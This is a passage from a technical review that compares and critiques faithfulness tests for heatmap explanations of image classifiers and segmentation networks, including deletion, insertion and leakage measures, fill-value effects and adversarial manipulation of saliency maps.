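Somani and Prasad compared nine explanation methods on a ResNet-50 classifier. On the PASCAL VOC photographs, the average intersection over union with the true outlines ranged from 0.40 for KernelSHAP and VarGrad (which measures how input gradients vary across noisy copies) to 0.71 for Grad-CAM++. Maps from Grad-CAM and LIME, another method that hides parts of the image, often overlapped each other by less than 0.4. Somani and Prasad also report that Grad-CAM covered only 50 to 60 percent of the object on average, although its intersection over union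 was 0.70. These two figures can't come from the same set of masks, because intersection over union can't exceed the share of the object covered. The coverage figure uses masks from another network as its reference, and the cut-offs may also have differed.

Somani and Prasad got much better results from combining several maps when they used them only as hints for SAM2, a large general-purpose segmentation network. They gave SAM2 the strongest and weakest points as examples of object and background. Its outlines reached an intersection over union of 78.4 percent, close to the 79.4 percent of a network trained on hand-drawn outlines. Somani and Prasad attribute this largely to SAM2's ability to correct poor hints. Because SAM2 had already learned from an enormous number of outlines, the result is weak evidence for the quality of the maps.

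Training on heatmaps also makes the segmentation network harder to explain later. If its heatmap resembles the classifier's, the agreement doesn't confirm either map, because the segmentation network learned to reproduce the classifier's heatmap.

### The same tests on a segmentation network

Localization would be an even weaker test of explanations for the U-Net than it is for the classifiers. A last-layer Grad-CAM map only repeats the logits, so it ranks pixels in the same order as they do, except where it clips values to zero. The precision-recall score depends only on that order, so the map would score close to the U-Net's 0.404 on pneumothorax and easily beat all eight methods in the study. It would probably also share much of the U-Net's repeatability.

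A segmentation version of the study would have to use the U-Net's output as the baseline. Each heatmap would be informative only where it adds to the predicted outline, such as by highlighting a chest tube on the other side of the image. To measure repeatability, one would make heatmaps for the same target region from two separately trained U-Nets and compare them outside that region, where agreement can't come from the outline. Painting out the tube and rerunning each U-Net would then show whether it had used the tube.

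## Deletion tests of segmentation explanations on Pascal VOC

Painting out a chest tube and rerunning the network tests one explanation of one image. A deletion test standardizes this procedure so that researchers can average the results over many images. In March 2026, Sakib and colleagues published a benchmark of such tests for segmentation networks.

The benchmark uses three pretrained networks, none of them a U-Net: DeepLabV3, FCN (one of the earliest segmentation designs) and LRASPP (a small network meant for phones). The images come from Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and the Semantic Boundaries Dataset (SBD), which supplies outlines for Pascal VOC photographs. Because both datasets draw on the same collection, agreement between them is weak evidence that a result would hold for street scenes or scans.

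Sakib and colleagues compared four methods. The first averages the gradient over each channel, as Seg-Grad-CAM does, and the second keeps it elementwise, as Seg-XRes-CAM does with a small window. The third, region masking, uses no gradients; it hides one region of the image at a time and records how much the target's score falls. The fourth is their own method, Dual-Evidence Attribution, which combines gradients with region masking and gives the most weight to places where the two agree.

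### Target deletion drop, off-target drop and leakage

For each object, the test deletes the highest-ranked pixels inside the target region $M$ and runs the network again. If $s$ is the score of the target, $x$ the photograph and $x'$ the photograph after the deletion, the target deletion drop is

$$D_{\text{target}} = s(x) - s(x')$$

A large drop means that the pixels ranked highest did matter. The off-target drop, $D_{\text{off}}$, is the corresponding change outside the object's outline, and a lower value is better. The leakage ratio compares the two:

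$$\text{leakage} = \frac{|D_{\text{off}}|}{D_{\text{target}}}$$

Suppose a deletion test of one heatmap gives a drop of 0.4 on a cow and a change of 0.1 off it, so the leakage ratio is 0.25. If another heatmap gives 0.2 and 0.1, its ratio is 0.5, although the change off the cow is the same. The ratio therefore penalizes a weak effect on the target as well as a strong one elsewhere.

The benchmark also includes an insertion test, which starts from an emptied image, restores the highest-ranked pixels and measures how much the score rises. A stability score measures how similar a heatmap remains when the image changes slightly.

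### Four methods, two rankings

Region masking was the most faithful method by the deletion test, with a target drop of at least 0.45 on SBD and 0.52 on Pascal VOC. Elementwise gradients produced drops of 0.223 and 0.287, but they were the most stable method, scoring 0.978 on both datasets. They were also the fastest, because they need only one backward pass, whereas region masking runs the network again for every region.

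The combined method had larger target drops than the gradient methods in all completed runs, but not larger than region masking alone. Adding gradients therefore made the maps less faithful by this measure. Sakib and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a trade-off between faithfulness and stability. But stability is only useful if the map is faithful, since a method that returned the same map for every image would be perfectly stable.

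The insertion test ranks the methods quite differently. The table gives the mean gain and the standard deviation across runs, and higher is better.

| Method | SBD | Pascal VOC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled gradients | 0.281 ± 0.196 | 0.123 ± 0.094 |
| Elementwise gradients | 0.226 ± 0.199 | 0.060 ± 0.009 |
| Region masking | 0.097 ± 0.037 | 0.031 ± 0.013 |
| Combination | 0.114 ± 0.047 | 0.074 ± 0.017 |

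Pooled gradients come first on both datasets and region masking comes last. The method that discards the gradient's position therefore beats the one that keeps it, the opposite of what the algebra of the last layer would suggest. Sakib and colleagues explain that broader maps do better on insertion even when they are less selective on the other tests. The lead of pooled gradients on SBD is small compared with the spread between runs.

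Deletion and insertion can disagree even when both work properly, because deletion tests whether a map finds parts that nothing else can replace, while insertion tests whether it finds parts that are enough by themselves. If a network can recognize a bus from either its wheels or its windows, deleting the wheels leaves the score unchanged, but inserting only the wheels into an empty image restores the full score. If the network needs both, deleting the wheels destroys the score, and inserting them alone doesn't raise it. Region masking hides one region at a time, so it can find only the irreplaceable parts, which may be why it does so badly on insertion.

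### How many measurements there are

The averages cover 11 runs on SBD and 6 on Pascal VOC, and every run counts equally. Eleven runs don't divide evenly among three networks, so at least one network has more weight than another in the SBD averages.

A different problem with the Pascal VOC figures is that the six runs amount to only three measurements, one per network, because the random seed made practically no difference. The off-target drop of elementwise gradients averaged 0.982, with a standard deviation of 1.228. Most of that average comes from DeepLabV3, whose drop was about 2.565 with both seeds, compared with about 0.265 for FCN and 0.116 for LRASPP. Counting each of these three values twice, once per seed, gives almost exactly the published mean and standard deviation.

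Without DeepLabV3, the mean would be 0.19, so we can't conclude from the 0.982 that elementwise gradients leak badly in general. Sakib and colleagues attribute the outlier to that one network. A table with a row for each network would have been more useful than the averages.

### Testing masking with masking

Region masking does well on the deletion test partly because both measure how much the score drops when a region is hidden. Suppose that hiding three regions of a cow, one at a time, lowers the cow's score by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Region masking ranks the regions in that order. If the deletion test starts by removing the top region in the same way, the score drops by 0.5 again, because this step repeats the measurement that produced the map. The test provides new information only when it removes several regions together, for example about whether the second region still matters once the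 first is gone.

A faithful map should contain measured effects, so the result is defensible, but the deletion score then checks consistency more than it compares methods. It also cannot detect errors shared by the map and the test. If a grey patch makes the network predict road, for example, the patch lowers the cow's score both when the map is made and when the test runs, whatever it covers. Building the map with one kind of filling and testing it with another would reduce the advantage. The KernelSHAP study of CT scans had the same weakness.

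The benchmark's results table also has no results for a random ordering of the pixels, so it is hard to know how much of the 0.223 drop comes from the ranking and how much would follow from deleting any pixels of the object.

### Context as a fault

Restricting the deletion to the object has one real benefit. A heatmap that just repeats the predicted outline gives every pixel inside it the same value, so it can't rank them and should do no better than chance. That removes the easiest way for a segmentation heatmap to score well. (A logit map is harder to exclude, because it does rank the pixels inside the outline.)

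The drawback is that a heatmap can't score higher on this test for finding context. If a network relies on a bicycle to label its rider, a faithful heatmap for the rider highlights the bicycle, but the target deletion drop ignores the bicycle because it lies outside the rider's outline. The leakage ratio is worse because it counts effects that cross the outline as errors, and a network that uses context has such effects. Experiments that remove objects from photographs have shown that segmentation networks do use context.

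In some of the failures that Sakib and colleagues show, the map highlights a textured object that often appears beside the target, which they describe as residual off-target emphasis. This may be an error, but the map could also be right, because a network would learn to use such an object as a cue. One could test this by deleting the highlighted pixels outside the target's outline and comparing the effect on the target with that of deleting random pixels at the same distance from it. A larger effect from the highlighted pixels would suggest that the map is right. The other failures are more clearly errors, since the maps miss part of the object on thin structures and faint edges.

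### What replaces a deleted pixel

A deletion test must replace the pixels it removes, and the clearest measurements of how much the replacement matters come from a classifier. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, the breast MRI study from September 2026, tested explanations of a transformer that classifies scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. The researchers removed patches from 116 test scans in steps of 5 percent and plotted the network's confidence. The score is the area under that curve, so a lower value means confidence fell sooner.

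The deletion tests used four ways of removing a patch. Two fill it with an extreme value, called black or white, that lies outside the range of every test scan. A third fills it with the lowest intensity in the same scan. The fourth, attention masking, stops the transformer from using the patch, without inserting a replacement value.

| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
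| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Under black masking, Grad-CAM beat random order by 0.008, which is less than the uncertainty in either method's score. Under attention masking, the gap was 0.176. Both tests used the same maps and network, so a researcher who tried only black masking would have concluded that Grad-CAM is no better than random order on this network.

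The difference comes from the score for random order, which rose from 0.355 to 0.512 while Grad-CAM's hardly moved. Black patches evidently ruined the prediction wherever they fell. If the curve tracks confidence in the correct class, a network that produces the same output for every scan averages one third over three classes, and all the scores with black patches are close to that. The study also attributes the effect to artefacts that were absent from the network's training data.

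Black seems to work poorly as a fill value because it could not occur in a real scan, not because it is dark. The scan's lowest intensity is also dark, but filling patches with it separated Grad-CAM from random order by 0.153, nearly as well as attention masking.

HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM in all four columns. Draelos and Carin's proof that HiResCAM is exact does not cover a transformer like this one. HiResCAM also scored worse on the insertion test, at 0.583 against 0.637. But when the researchers averaged the maps over the three classes using the absolute values of the gradients, HiResCAM's deletion score stayed nearly the same (0.421), while Grad-CAM's worsened to 0.475. Grad-CAM's lead therefore depended on class-specific information. The ranking of the two methods on this network cannot be assumed to hold for a U-Net, but the result shows that an elementwise method does not guarantee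 a better score.

The order of the top methods is also uncertain. Over the first 30 percent of removals, Gradient Attention Rollout, which combines a transformer's attention weights with gradients, scored 0.110 and Grad-CAM scored 0.117. Over the full curve, the two tie on deletion and Grad-CAM is slightly ahead on insertion. Another method, GMAR, scores 0.412 under attention masking in one of the study's tables and about 0.446 in another, a large enough difference to change whether it ranks above HiResCAM. The classifier was right on only 57 percent of the test scans, though a faithful map should describe a weak network as accurately as a strong one.

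Attention masking isn't available for DeepLabV3, FCN or a U-Net, because a convolution can't ignore a position. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (2026), Zhu and colleagues instead fill the gaps with a diffusion model, which generates content consistent with the rest of the image. They report that this significantly changes how attribution methods are judged. For segmentation, such filling could restore what the test removed, as inpainting sometimes does. If the test deleted a patch from the middle of a cow, the diffusion model would probably fill it with more of the cow. The patch would then be scored as unimportant even if the network had used it.

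### Keeping only the highlighted pixels of buildings

*XAI Evaluation Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) shows the consequences of unnatural images. It compares six CAM methods on a network that outlines buildings in aerial photographs. The framework removes every pixel with a heatmap value above 0.4, runs the network and counts correct and incorrect pixels against the true outline. It then repeats the test, keeping only the highlighted pixels. On the intact photographs, the network found 93.6 percent of the building pixels and wrongly marked 1.4 percent of the background as building.

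| Method | Building found after removal | Building found, highlighted pixels only | Background marked as building, highlighted pixels only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 85.7% | 54.8% | 72.9% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 75.1% | 49.0% | 59.2% |
| XGrad-CAM | 85.6% | 52.9% | 70.8% |
| Score-CAM | 49.1% | 74.8% | 45.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | 89.0% | 47.5% | 40.3% |
| Ablation-CAM | 85.6% | 51.1% | 67.8% |

Score-CAM ranked best in the framework because removing the pixels it highlighted did the most damage to the building segmentation and keeping them preserved the most of it. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map and weights the map by the network's resulting score, so a method that uses masking has again done best on a test based on masking. The comparison also doesn't report how much of the image each heatmap covers at the 0.4 cut-off. A method that highlights twice as many building pixels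 would do more damage when they are removed and preserve more when they are kept, even if it ranked pixels no better.

The last column matters most. With only the Grad-CAM pixels visible, the network marked nearly three quarters of the background as building. Buildings cover about 20 percent of the pixels, so marking pixels at random would be correct about 20 percent of the time. Only 16 percent of the pixels the network marked as building were correct. The network had stopped working, so its output is poor evidence of which pixels it uses on a normal photograph.

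To credit methods for highlighting context, the framework adds a test in which the network receives all the true building pixels together with the highlighted ones. Since the building is fully visible, a method should do well if it also highlights useful surroundings. With Grad-CAM, the network found only 57.7 percent of the building pixels and marked 51.9 percent of the background as building. With Score-CAM, it found 86.0 percent of the building pixels and wrongly marked 37.9 percent of the background. The paper presents these results as evidence that surrounding pixels matter to the prediction.

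The highlighted surroundings may well matter, but the blanked-out areas could produce the same numbers even if the network made no use of context. The test lacks a control image containing only the building pixels. If the network did just as badly on that image, the highlighted surroundings would have added nothing. If it did better, they would have done harm, perhaps by breaking the image into odd shapes.

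The framework's text and tables also disagree on Score-CAM's precision in the test that keeps only highlighted pixels. The text gives 0.94, while the table gives 0.29. The counts of correct and incorrect pixels support the table.

### Scores across the layers of a U-Net decoder

Unlike these tests, *SegClarity* (Brini, Rahal and colleagues, 2025) compares the layers of a U-Net. The network has to separate main text, marginal notes and decorations in scans of medieval manuscripts. The researchers trained two U-Nets, one with 31 million parameters and one with fewer than 17,000, and applied four attribution methods, including Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, at five places between the deepest decoder block and the final layer. They left out Grad-CAM's last ReLU so that its maps could contain negative values.

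One of their measures, infidelity, is related to deletion. It asks whether the heatmap $\phi$ predicts how much the output $f$ changes when something, $\delta$, disappears from the image:

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta \Big[ \big( \delta^\top \phi(x) - (f(x) - f(x - \delta)) \big)^2 \Big]$$

If the heatmap implies a drop of 0.5 and the output falls by 0.3, the squared error is 0.04; a perfect score is zero. Within each square of 32 by 32 pixels, Brini and colleagues delete only the pixels that belong to the class they are explaining. They chose this size by experiment, because squares smaller than 16 pixels hardly affected the output and very large ones destroyed it. In one example, a blank square in the main text made the network label some of the surrounding text as marginal notes, so here too the deletion added a misleading feature to the image.

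They also propose a new measure, the Attribution Concordance Score. It treats positive attribution inside the class as correct, and positive attribution outside it and negative attribution inside it as errors. Suppose a heatmap has a total of +6 and −2 inside the class and +3 and −5 outside. Precision is 6/(6 + 3) = 0.67, recall is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75, and the score is their harmonic mean, 0.71. (The published formula leaves the minus sign on the 2, which would give an impossible recall of 1.5, so the magnitude must be what they intended.)

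For all the attribution methods, infidelity and the concordance score were best in the higher layers of the decoder, especially the final layer. The lowest concordance scores tended to come from the deepest block. This is weak evidence that developers should explain the last layer, because a last-layer Grad-CAM map repeats the logits, so its concordance score is bound to be good if the segmentation is. A copy of the output should also do well on infidelity. When part of a text line is removed, the output for "text" falls there, and a map that is bright wherever the output is high predicts this correctly. Brini and colleagues themselves note that attribution maps often closely resemble the segmentation.

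Like the leakage ratio, the concordance score penalizes a heatmap for showing context that the network really uses. If a network recognized marginal notes partly by the main text beside them, a faithful heatmap would highlight that text and score lower as a result.

Brini and colleagues compared their score with the judgments of document analysis specialists who had not worked on the study. The specialists gave a heatmap the top grade if its positive values lay on the pixels of the class. The score is defined in nearly the same way, so agreement was to be expected. Some maps that looked right got low scores, so Brini and colleagues added a step that suppresses faint values before scoring. This makes the score fit people's preferences better, but there is no reason to think it makes the score a better measure of what the network used.

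The researchers judged that RISE gave no meaningful maps of the manuscripts, though it worked on street scenes. They attribute this to the textured backgrounds and sparse text. The failure also casts doubt on deletion tests for such images. If hiding random parts of a page produces no usable signal, a score based on hiding parts of a page may not contain much either.

### Manipulating a heatmap through the image

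A heatmap can also change when the segmentation doesn't. Research on classifiers, cited in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, had found that imperceptible changes to an image can alter its saliency map. Rokas Gipiškis and colleagues found that altering the input can manipulate a segmentation network's explanations too.

An attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to the image that moves the heatmap $H$ towards a chosen picture $H^*$ and leaves the output $f$ where it was. A general form of the search is

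$$\min_\delta \; \lVert H(x + \delta) - H^* \rVert^2 + \gamma \lVert f(x + \delta) - f(x) \rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets how strictly the output has to stay the same. On a classifier the second term protects a handful of scores, and on a segmentation network it protects a label for every pixel, which might be expected to make the attack harder.

A function can keep nearly the same value while its slope changes completely. For example, the slope of $f(x) = x + \sin(1000x)/1000$ falls from 2 at $x = 0$ to 0 at $x = 0.00314$, while its value rises by only about 0.003. If $x$ is a pixel's value, the input gradient would make the pixel look important in one image and irrelevant in the other, though nobody could tell the two images apart.

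The gradient is correct both times in this example, so the error is in treating a local slope as a measure of importance. That distinction would matter little to a doctor shown a heatmap over the wrong organ.

Ordinary stability scores don't rule out such an attack. Brini and colleagues measured the largest change in a heatmap over 10 random disturbances of each image. An attacker searches for the worst disturbance, and ten random tries in a space of several hundred thousand pixel values are unlikely to come near it. The 0.978 for elementwise gradients on Pascal VOC was likewise measured only on the benchmark's disturbances, and a deliberate search might find worse ones.

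A deletion test on the altered image could expose the manipulation. If the attack has moved the heatmap to a part of the photograph that doesn't affect the target, deleting that part will leave the segmentation almost unchanged. The test would have to allow deletions outside the object, though, because an attacker would probably put the false explanation there.
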